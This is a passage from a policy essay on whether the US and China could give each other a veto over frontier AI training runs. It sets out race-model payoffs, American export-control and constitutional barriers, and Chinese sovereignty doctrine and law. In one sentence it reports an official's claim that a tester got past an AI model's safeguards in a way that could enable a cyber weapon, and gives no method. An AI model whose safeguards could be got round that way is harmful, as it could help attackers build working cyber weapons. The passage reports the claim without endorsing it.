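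| Assumptions | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | Risk above which the leader joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* is 1.5; defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 16.7% |
| As in the first row, but defeat is worth 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 23.1% |
| As in the first row, but catastrophe is worth −1 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 9.1% |
| *U* is 1.2 and defeat is worth 0.8 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 10.7% |
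| As in the first row, but the agreement is worth only 0.8 to the leader | 1.08 | 0.27 | 33.3% |

The follower joins in every row as long as the agreement is worth 1 to it, but the leader's decision is much less stable. If defeat is bearable, the leader has less to fear from racing and holds out longer. If catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below the agreement, the leader joins even at a 10 percent risk. The fourth row roughly represents Fearon's world, in which nuclear weapons protect the loser and limit what the winner can take. In that row, the leader is almost indifferent, and the difference between the two states shrinks from 0.81 to about 0.22.

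The last row concerns an assumption that fits a symmetric veto poorly. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement preserves the present rough balance of power, so they can give it the same value for both sides. But a veto that applies only at the frontier would let the follower catch up. If the leader counts its AI lead as part of the present balance, it would lose something that the model leaves out, and the follower would gain something extra. If the agreement is worth 0.8 to the leader, the leader would not join until the race carried a one-in-three risk of catastrophe.

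They also assume that the agreement prevents the catastrophe, but a veto only allows each side to refuse a request and doesn't require it to. If Beijing approved every request after getting the chips it wanted, American companies would train the same dangerous models slightly later, and the leader would have given up the chips without getting safety in return.

*U* and *p* also vary separately in the model, though in reality they may well rise together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the same beliefs make the race look both worth winning and extremely dangerous. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. A system that powerful would also be hard to control. So a leader that raises *U* to 2 should perhaps raise *p* as well. If *p* is 0.4,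 racing is worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the leader joins.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint provided the other shows it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better to race whatever the other did. This distinction matters because Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

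The leader could reply that a state with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be more careful, which lowers *p* without anyone else's permission. Aarne and Petrie concede that their model leaves this out and so makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are. But the reply works only if the leader does slow down when it is ahead, and competition between American companies makes that doubtful.

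Nobody can measure these quantities, so the decision depends on officials' own estimates. Bessent's remark that China is years behind in making advanced chips suggests he thinks *w* is high, and Trump's dismissals of the danger from AI suggest he thinks *p* is low. Someone who holds both beliefs would refuse a symmetric veto under almost any version of the model.

### What the leader gains and the follower gives up

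The leader also benefits from a symmetric veto, because it could stop a follower that was about to overtake it, and leads in technology do not last forever. The model already includes part of this benefit, because an agreement removes the leader's 20 percent chance of losing. But the leader may be wrong about that 20 percent. A Chinese laboratory might find a much better training method, or the American estimate of Chinese progress might be out of date. The less certain the leader is of its position, the more it should be willing to give up for a guarantee against being overtaken.

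Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the means of detecting a secret Chinese training run. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors could inspect. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used them to train a military AI, the project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is roughly right, the American key would be useful for years. But the estimate assumes far more inspection than a signature on a chip provides, and better algorithms would shorten the time.

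To get its veto, the follower would also have to give up secrecy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Secrecy can be especially useful to the weaker side because it hides that side's weakness and lets it prepare a surprise. A follower that joined would also give up its own chance of winning outright. In the worked example, racing is worth 0.27 to the follower, a quarter of what it is worth to the leader, so the follower gives up less than the leader does.

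*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the follower's chance of a surprise, and in its model the follower is harder to restrain. Under a moratorium on superintelligence, both states pause and each keeps its earlier odds of eventually winning. A state that secretly races instead gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state will therefore keep to the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is bad enough compared with the value of a safe win.

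In the baseline case, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The threshold for keeping to the pause is then about 5.18 times the rival's chance of winning, minus 1. A leader whose rival has a 20 percent chance keeps to the pause even if it thinks catastrophe is only 0.04 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower, whose rival has an 80 percent chance, keeps to it only if it thinks catastrophe is more than 3.1 times as bad. The follower's threshold is higher because cheating helps it more. Racing while the other side pauses would raise the follower's chance of winning from 20 percent to about 53 percent, but the leader's only from 80 percent to about 95 percent.

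The two models lead to opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about how an agreement affects the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader keeps its 80 percent chance throughout the pause, so it has little reason to object. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an equal agreement replaces both states' chances, so the leader must give up its advantage. A symmetric veto over frontier runs is closer to the second case, because the follower may keep training until it catches up. If a treaty froze the gap instead, Washington would have much less reason to object, and Beijing would have to decide whether to accept second place.

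## Which American laws stand in the way of a Chinese veto?

A president willing to accept a Chinese veto in exchange for a check on Chinese training would still have to overcome legal barriers, including many rules meant to keep advanced technology away from China. Most of those rules are licence requirements that government departments wrote and can lift, sometimes within days. The harder legal problem is that no statute clearly lets the government make an American company get anyone's permission before it trains a model on its own chips.

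The earlier example of the Texas company shows where each law applies. A Chinese official (the reviewer) has to read the company's request, perhaps visit its data centre and test its model, and then sign or refuse.

### The file goes to Beijing

The company begins by sending Beijing a description of the run. This step involves the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology" with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a document can be an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

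Whether the document needs a licence depends partly on its contents. Commerce's control list includes detailed information about how to design or make advanced AI chips, and Commerce would normally refuse permission to send it to China. A bare description of a run's size and purpose contains little of this information, so the contents of the paperwork for a single run probably wouldn't trigger a licence requirement.

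The recipient's identity is more likely to create a legal obstacle. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. For most of them, the restriction covers everything subject to the export regulations, however ordinary. In March 2025 Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the kind of laboratory that China might ask to assess an American training run. The experts who advise a Chinese reviewer may therefore be on the list even if the reviewer's ministry is not. Removing an organisation requires a unanimous vote by a committee drawn from several departments, but Commerce can license a particular exchange without removing the organisation from the list.

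The list has already been part of the bargaining with Beijing. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended it to affiliates of listed organisations, and in November it suspended that change for a year as part of a trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### A visit to the data centre

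Export law still applies if the reviewer doesn't trust the form and flies to Texas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a conversation can be a release, and so can letting someone look at equipment if that reveals the technology. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* guidance exempts citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, but a visiting Chinese official would not fall into any of these groups. It also exempts research that scientists ordinarily publish, but frontier laboratories keep their training methods private.

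Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Bureau's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology in it. The reviewer could probably walk along the racks and count the chips without that counting as a release.

To study the lock on those chips, Chinese engineers would want to take the guarantee processor apart, and under Aarne and Petrie's proposal China would build one of the two processors in each device. Engineers on both sides would have to exchange detailed chip designs, and Commerce's current policy is to refuse licences for that. This may be the most awkward point in export law for the veto, which depends on hardware that both governments have examined. The signing key is less of a problem. The regulations restrict passwords and decryption keys used to release controlled technology, but a key that only signs permissions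 doesn't reveal any such technology.

Americans who help the reviewer could break a separate rule. The 2018 Act directs the president to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains. If the reviewer belonged to such a service, a Texas engineer who explained the training run to him might be giving unlawful "support". A government scientist could give the briefing instead, because the regulation *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* makes an exception for federal employees doing their official work. A July 2024 proposal, the Bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024), would extend the rule to other intelligence bodies and military users, which would cover more of the people China might send.

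The other half of the veto requires locked chips in China, and Commerce has recently shown some flexibility about exporting chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. An American laboratory must test each shipment before it goes to China, and China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. Commerce could presumably ask the same laboratory to check that a treaty lock works. It still presumes refusal for more powerful chips.

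The Commerce Department's rule on data centres with Chinese customers, in force since 19 November, hardly affects the reviewer, who wants the power to stop a computation in Texas and has no need to run one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at 12 million on Commerce's performance scale, which is roughly 760 H100s.

### Testing the model

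Beijing might ask to test the company's last model before approving its next one. If the company handed over the weights, the reviewer could copy everything that made the model valuable. For a time, the American export control list covered such weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January 2025 under the Biden administration, added an entry for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish them. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies could not have stored such weights in China or any other country under an American arms embargo.

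The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres, formally rescinds it and adds that nobody ever enforced it. The rescission also removed the entry for model weights, so Commerce has no standing list entry specifically for weights, though it can still control a particular model by writing to the developer.

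The reviewer could also test the model over the internet while the weights stayed in Texas. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. To close this gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend export controls to remote access to controlled technology. If the bill became law, the reviewer might need a licence to test the model this way. A test inside sealed hardware that sent only the score to Beijing would raise fewer legal difficulties, whether or not the bill became law.

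### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department can quickly change what foreigners may see. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

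Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. A former State Department lawyer writing for Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein reports both accounts and considers the legal theory plausible but the facts unclear.

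Commerce began easing the controls within two weeks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a second letter that gave a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. The Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the original order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

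Commerce acted quickly, but on uncertain legal grounds. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, it relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether answering a user's question "releases" a model, since the user never sees the weights or the code. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. It is therefore doubtful, according to the essay, that Commerce can treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because a rival might use them to train a copy. A company that sued on 23 June made a similar argument, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

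A department that can bar every foreign national in an evening can presumably grant access to one Chinese official. But the June order covered only access to existing models, so Anthropic remained free to train new ones. A letter about a model still in training could keep foreign employees from working on it, which would hurt a laboratory that depends on them, though American staff could continue the training.

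The government has not published its framework for reviewing models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would be another barrier to Chinese review that the administration created and could remove.

### Weapons, data, money and the White House science office

Stricter rules apply if the model is for military use. The State Department controls weapons and technical help with them under the Arms Export Control Act, and its policy is to refuse licences for China. Congress also suspended munitions exports to China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, though a president can lift that suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. The munitions list does not cover commercial chatbots, but it probably would cover a model built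 to guide missiles. Parts of such a project might also be classified, in which case the president would have to authorise the disclosure. The negotiators could avoid these rules by exempting military models, but the veto would then not cover the training runs that Beijing has most reason to fear.

The reviewer might ask what data the model will be trained on. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China access to sensitive personal data about large numbers of Americans. The thresholds range from 100 people for genetic data to 100,000 for ordinary identifiers. The rule targets commercial arrangements, such as data sales and supplier contracts, and exempts official government business. A review under an agreement between the two governments could probably use that exemption, and the Justice Department can license deals that the exemption doesn't cover.

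Outbound-investment rules matter even less. Treasury forbids Americans to invest in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and in December 2025 Congress gave the rules a statutory basis. Reviewing a training run is not an investment, so the rules would apply only if the two countries set up something like a jointly owned company to make the locks. Even then, Treasury can grant exemptions in the national interest.

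The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to annual spending laws since 2011, is the best-known American ban on working with China. It applies to NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, though it is often cited as if it covered the whole government. Neither may spend money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically authorises the work, or unless they certify 30 days ahead, after consulting the FBI, that it carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no Chinese officials implicated in human rights abuses. A scheme in which each side examines the other's most advanced models would be hard to certify.

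The amendment does not cover Commerce, State, Treasury or the intelligence agencies, so a president could give the work to one of them. It does cover the science office, but the office's director took part in talks with Chinese officials in 2011 despite the ban. The Justice Department's lawyers advised that Congress could not stop the president from choosing his own diplomats, while Congress's auditors concluded that the office had spent about $3,500 illegally.

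### When Beijing refuses

So far the law has mostly restricted what the company may show the reviewer. The company must also be obliged to stop if the reviewer refuses to sign. The lock on the company's chips can stop it mechanically, but someone must first make the company install locked chips and retire its old ones.

Export law is a poor tool for stopping AI training inside the United States. A Texas company that trains a model in Texas, with American staff and its own chips, exports nothing. The June executive order on frontier models explicitly avoids creating a licensing system. According to a Just Security analysis, the order could not have created one without an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly block any attempt. The classic precedent is from 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even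 during the Korean War.

A president would try to extend an older law to cover the veto. Emergency sanctions powers cover many dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but they would be hard to apply to a purely domestic training run, and Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them. Free speech protections may also be an obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. A veto that a foreign government could use without giving a reason would be hard to reconcile with those protections.

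The companies could instead agree to the veto by contract. That might work for a few laboratories that already want a verified slowdown, but it would not bind any competitor that declined to sign.

### Who can make the deal

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent, which means 67 votes when everyone attends. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need substantial support from both.

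Even a ratified treaty might not bind the Texas company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when a treaty needs legislation to take effect inside the country, the president cannot give it that effect by his own order. A treaty on AI training would almost certainly need legislation, if only to set penalties and pay for inspectors.

American law can accommodate foreign inspectors in private businesses, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate consented to the treaty in 1997, and the next year Congress passed a law that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. They need the owner's consent or a warrant, and the president may turn them away on national security grounds. The government can be liable if they leak a company's trade secrets. These inspectors report what they find, but they cannot stop a factory from making its next product.

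Congress could approve the deal by statute instead of the Senate approving it as a treaty. A statute needs a simple majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate. The same statute could grant the domestic powers, so it is the more practical choice for a veto. A president acting alone could sign an executive agreement or make a political promise that is not legally binding. Either would be much quicker, but neither would give him new power over the Texas company. He would also have to tell Congress, because the law on reporting international agreements now covers important non-binding ones.

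22 U.S.C. 2573 limits what a president can do alone in arms control. The government may not commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. It is debatable whether a training run counts as an armament. Most frontier models begin as commercial products, and few people would call a model that drafts contracts a weapon. But the same model may later help plan military operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's software, and much of the case for staying ahead of China rests on such uses. An administration that had defended the American lead on military grounds would find it awkward to argue that limiting that lead had no military significance.

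A non-binding promise might escape the statute because it would not legally commit the country to anything. Senators who want to resist a deal could use the statute to argue against it, but courts probably would not enforce its limit, since judges have been reluctant to hear disputes between members of Congress and the president over foreign affairs.

### Can a foreign government hold the key?

Even if Congress approved it, the arrangement would let a foreign state make a decision about private American business. This has some precedent in American law. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. Exceptions needed every member's agreement, so France could block an American company's sale. But CoCom's members were allies, and Congress had already given the executive wide powers over exports.

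Courts are warier when outsiders make rules for conduct inside the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the members of an ozone treaty had made after the Senate consented to it. The court thought that treating those decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional questions about handing legislative power to an international body. A veto over training runs could raise the same questions, since it would consist almost entirely of decisions made after the Senate's consent.

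Two cases about neighbours suggest how Congress might draft a law that avoids this problem. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential streets unless most nearby property owners agreed. In 1928 it struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours stop a philanthropist from building a home for the elderly. The Court saw a difference between letting neighbours relax a ban the city had imposed for good reasons and letting them impose their own, perhaps out of selfishness or caprice.

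By analogy, Congress would do better to prohibit frontier runs itself, on safety grounds, and then allow those that both governments approve. A law that left the runs legal but let Beijing forbid them would be more like Seattle's. Neither case involved a foreign government, and a modern court might not find the analogy persuasive. The safer draft also has a political drawback, since members of Congress would have to vote for a general ban on the most advanced American training.

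The company could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If a refusal stopped one training run, the company could still use its data centre for plenty of other work, and courts usually deny compensation when a regulation leaves property with substantial value. An operating-licence veto that shut down the chips altogether would give the company a much better claim. A leak of its trade secrets would too, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe money if it discloses secrets it promised to keep. These claims would make the veto more expensive, but a company that wins one ordinarily gets money, not an order allowing the run.

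### Does the law hold policy back or only record it?

The evidence on export controls suggests that the law records policy the executive branch has already chosen. Congress has exempted these rules from the usual requirement to give notice and take public comments, so when Commerce changed its policy on H200 sales in January, the change could take effect the same day. Commerce also suspended the Entity List extension when a truce with Beijing required it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the reviewer to see the Texas company's file, his staff could draft the exception.

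The view fails for powers that nobody has yet, because a president cannot get 67 Senate votes for a treaty, or a statute that makes companies use locked chips, by issuing licenses. Congress could pass the statute if it wanted to, so this obstacle is also a matter of policy, but the policy is Congress's rather than the president's. An administration that came to support a veto would still need Congress to support it too, and legislators who have promised that their chip-tracking bill contains no American kill switch seem unlikely to vote for a Chinese one.

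The executive can easily lift its own rules, which also weakens the American position in a negotiation. Commerce imposed and removed the June controls in eighteen days, and Beijing would notice that Commerce could withdraw the reviewer's licence just as fast. China would be accepting locks on its own computers for years in return for an American promise that might not outlast the president who made it. Part of the reason to go to Congress is therefore to persuade Beijing, since a statute or treaty would make the promise harder to break, though a later Congress can repeal a statute and presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties on their own authority.

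The table sorts the barriers by who can remove them.

| Who can remove it | Barrier | What removal would take |
|---|---|---|
| An agency | Export controls on chips and chip technology, including deemed exports | A Commerce licence or a new rule |
| An agency | Entity List | A Commerce licence, or a unanimous committee vote to remove the name |
| An agency | Ban on supporting Chinese military intelligence | A Commerce licence; federal employees on official work are already exempt |
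| An agency | "Is informed" letter covering a particular model | A second letter from Commerce |
| An agency | Limits on access to Americans' personal data | The exemption for official business, or a Justice Department licence |
| An agency | Outbound-investment rules | A national-interest exemption from Treasury |
| The president | Suspension of munitions exports to China | A report to Congress that lifting it is in the national interest, then State Department approval |
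| The president | Classification of military projects | Permission to disclose |
| Congress | Wolf Amendment | A new law, though the president can avoid the ban by using another department |
| Congress | Limit on arms-control commitments, if it covers AI training | Senate consent to a treaty, or a statute |
| Congress | No clear power to require permission for domestic training runs | A statute, which would also have to survive challenges over speech, delegation and property |

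## Would China accept an American veto over its own training?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the follower joined an equal agreement under every assumption in the worked examples, because it has so little chance of winning the race. But the model sets the agreement's value to China at 1 and subtracts nothing for letting a foreign government decide what a Chinese company may train. No Chinese official appears to have said publicly whether China would accept this. China's doctrine, laws and record in other negotiations suggest that Beijing would bargain much harder than the model implies.

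The model shows how large the loss of sovereignty would have to be for China to refuse the agreement. In the basic example, racing is worth 0.27 to the follower, so China would refuse only if the American veto took away more than 73 percent of the agreement's value. If China feels protected by its nuclear weapons, it has less reason to accept American control over its computers. In the example where those weapons protect the loser and limit what the winner can take, racing is worth 0.79, so a loss of a little over 21 percent would be enough for China to refuse.

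American refusals would matter little until China reached the frontier, but China would have to accept locks on its chips, and American inspectors to check them, from the start.

### From tariffs to training runs

Non-interference has been a stated principle of Chinese foreign policy since 1954, when Beijing wrote it into an agreement with India as one of the "Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence". The principle reflects a historical grievance. After the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, foreign powers used treaties to hold down China's tariffs, and foreigners ran its customs service well into the twentieth century. Opponents in Beijing could easily describe an American veto over Chinese AI training as a return to that kind of foreign control.

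The government extended the principle to the internet in a 2010 white paper, and in 2015 Xi described "cyber sovereignty" as each country's right to choose its own path of online development and how to regulate it. Chinese diplomats went further at the United Nations in July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents "digital sovereignty" as the successor to cyber sovereignty. The ministry's position paper, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), claims for every country "the right to independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development including AI".

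If Washington refused a Chinese training run, it would override that kind of choice. But the passage seems to be objecting to American pressure on third countries to avoid Chinese technology, because it goes on to defend each country's right to choose its own AI products and adds that nobody should have to take sides. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes an industry analyst who warns against a few major powers using AI to control the world.

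Sovereignty in this sense does not rule out treaties, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to one. Xi, Trump and Putin endorsed the principle of state consent in November 2026, in a declaration reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They were objecting to the International Criminal Court, but the principle applies here too. Beijing's doctrine conflicts much more with an American veto imposed on China than with one that China accepts in exchange for a veto of its own.

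### Equal rights, the United Nations and technology blockades

Xi announced China's main statement on AI governance, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. The Initiative (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. A symmetric veto would instead give two countries an equal right to block frontier training. A Chinese diplomat could cite the clause against the veto, because the veto would make Chinese development depend on American consent, or in favour of it, because a veto at the frontier would let China catch up and then hold both countries to the same rule.

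Beijing also uses the initiative to oppose "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts this more gently, with a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Beijing would therefore see a veto that left American chip controls in place as a second restriction on top of the first. China would probably ask for the controls to be lifted, but even American advocates of talks, from McGuire to MacCarthy and Schonander, want to keep the controls out of the talks.

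China's preference for the United Nations is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The 2025 plan makes the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists disagreement over the UN's role among the main difficulties between the two countries. The UN now has a forum for AI governance, but it can only discuss training runs, not block them. All 193 member states took part in its first session in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

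Beijing has already shown that it will work outside the UN. When a journalist asked in September whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a shift towards the American approach, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel, but he also called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) quotes his conditions for the wider relationship as "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and a symmetric veto would meet at least the last of these.

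China would find a mutual veto harder to explain to other countries. In June the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). A month later, at China's initiative, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists equality and respect for sovereignty among the organization's founding principles. Some members would ask why two governments should decide the future of a technology that is supposed to belong to everyone.

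Still, China has long accepted privileges of this kind when it shares them. It is one of five states with a veto in the UN Security Council and one of five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. If it wanted the veto over AI, it could ask the Security Council to endorse the arrangement and describe the result as multilateral.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

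Chinese leaders accept in principle that governments may have to restrain AI for safety. In his July address to the World AI Conference, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) asked governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He also opposed stretching national security too far and "placing one country's security over that of others". The conference's closing statement asked leading AI companies to proceed prudently and put guardrails on frontier models.

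Beijing has been vaguer about speed. In September a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo neither supported nor rejected the idea. He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, and that China had published a new version of its AI safety framework the day before. His answer leaves room for negotiation without committing China to anything, which is sensible for a follower when people in the leading country start recommending restraint.

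The Chinese texts come closest to describing the procedures a veto would need when they discuss testing. In 2023 Beijing asked developers to build AI that others can review, monitor and trace, and the July 2026 position paper proposes global standards for assessing the risks of large models. Washington and Beijing would need something like those standards to judge each other's requests. But the 2025 plan also suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", under which each country would accept the other's test results. Under a veto, each country would instead judge the other's model for itself and could say no.

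### Foreign switches in Chinese chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or kill switch.

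The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it may have had other motives. Washington had just let H20 sales resume after banning them in April, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Over the following months officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip, and Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use domestic AI chips. But even if the accusation was partly a pretext, the Chinese government would find it difficult to explain why it was now agreeing to an operating-licence veto, which would give Washington the kind of control over Chinese computers that it had called a threat. Having each bloc build its own guarantee processors would ease some of the fear of hidden backdoors, but China could still object to an official American off-switch.

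China was trying to become self-reliant in chips well before this dispute. In 2024 the state set up a third national semiconductor fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in April 2025 Xi told the party's Politburo that China must master the high-end chips and basic software behind AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China, and argues that American controls have done more to provoke such efforts than to stop Chinese laboratories.

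China would become less willing to sign as it came to depend less on foreign chips. While it still needs them, Washington can offer them in return for a lock. Once Huawei can supply Chinese laboratories, Washington will have less to offer and will have to ask for an American key in chips that China designs and makes itself. With plenty of its own chips, China might also reach the frontier sooner and find a veto over American training less useful.

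### What an American reviewer could see

Chinese law restricts an American reviewer about as much as American law restricts a Chinese one. If the company in Guizhou asked Washington to approve its training run, the Data Security Law of 2021 would require it to get official permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body, and to pass a security assessment before sending "important data" abroad for other purposes. The state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has also covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry any engineer answering an American official's questions about a cluster.

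Export controls would be another obstacle. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempt technology that developers have already made public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface, so an American reviewer could probably test a Chinese model remotely, but it would be harder to get details of how the company trained it.

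Beijing has used such a list as a bargaining tool before. In August 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its restricted exports, which gave it a say in the deal. The October draft shows that China also has AI it wants to protect, an attitude people usually associate with the leader.

All of these rules concern permission, and in China the authorities that grant it answer to the same party leadership that would sign the treaty. Courts are unlikely to find that a company refused permission has a right to train its model. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it does not defy the party's leaders. Companies already have to submit public chatbots to the regulator before release, so they are used to needing the state's permission, though not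 for training. If Xi wanted the veto, he could clear the legal obstacles much faster than an American president could.

He could probably reverse himself just as fast. Article 31 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law bars China from implementing treaties in ways that harm its sovereignty, national security or public interests. Beijing could cite it to ignore an American veto it considered abusive. American negotiators would also worry about provincial officials protecting a local AI company. In the 2010s some local governments under-reported air pollution to protect their factories, and this changed only after Beijing sent its own inspectors.

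### The nuclear talks China would not join

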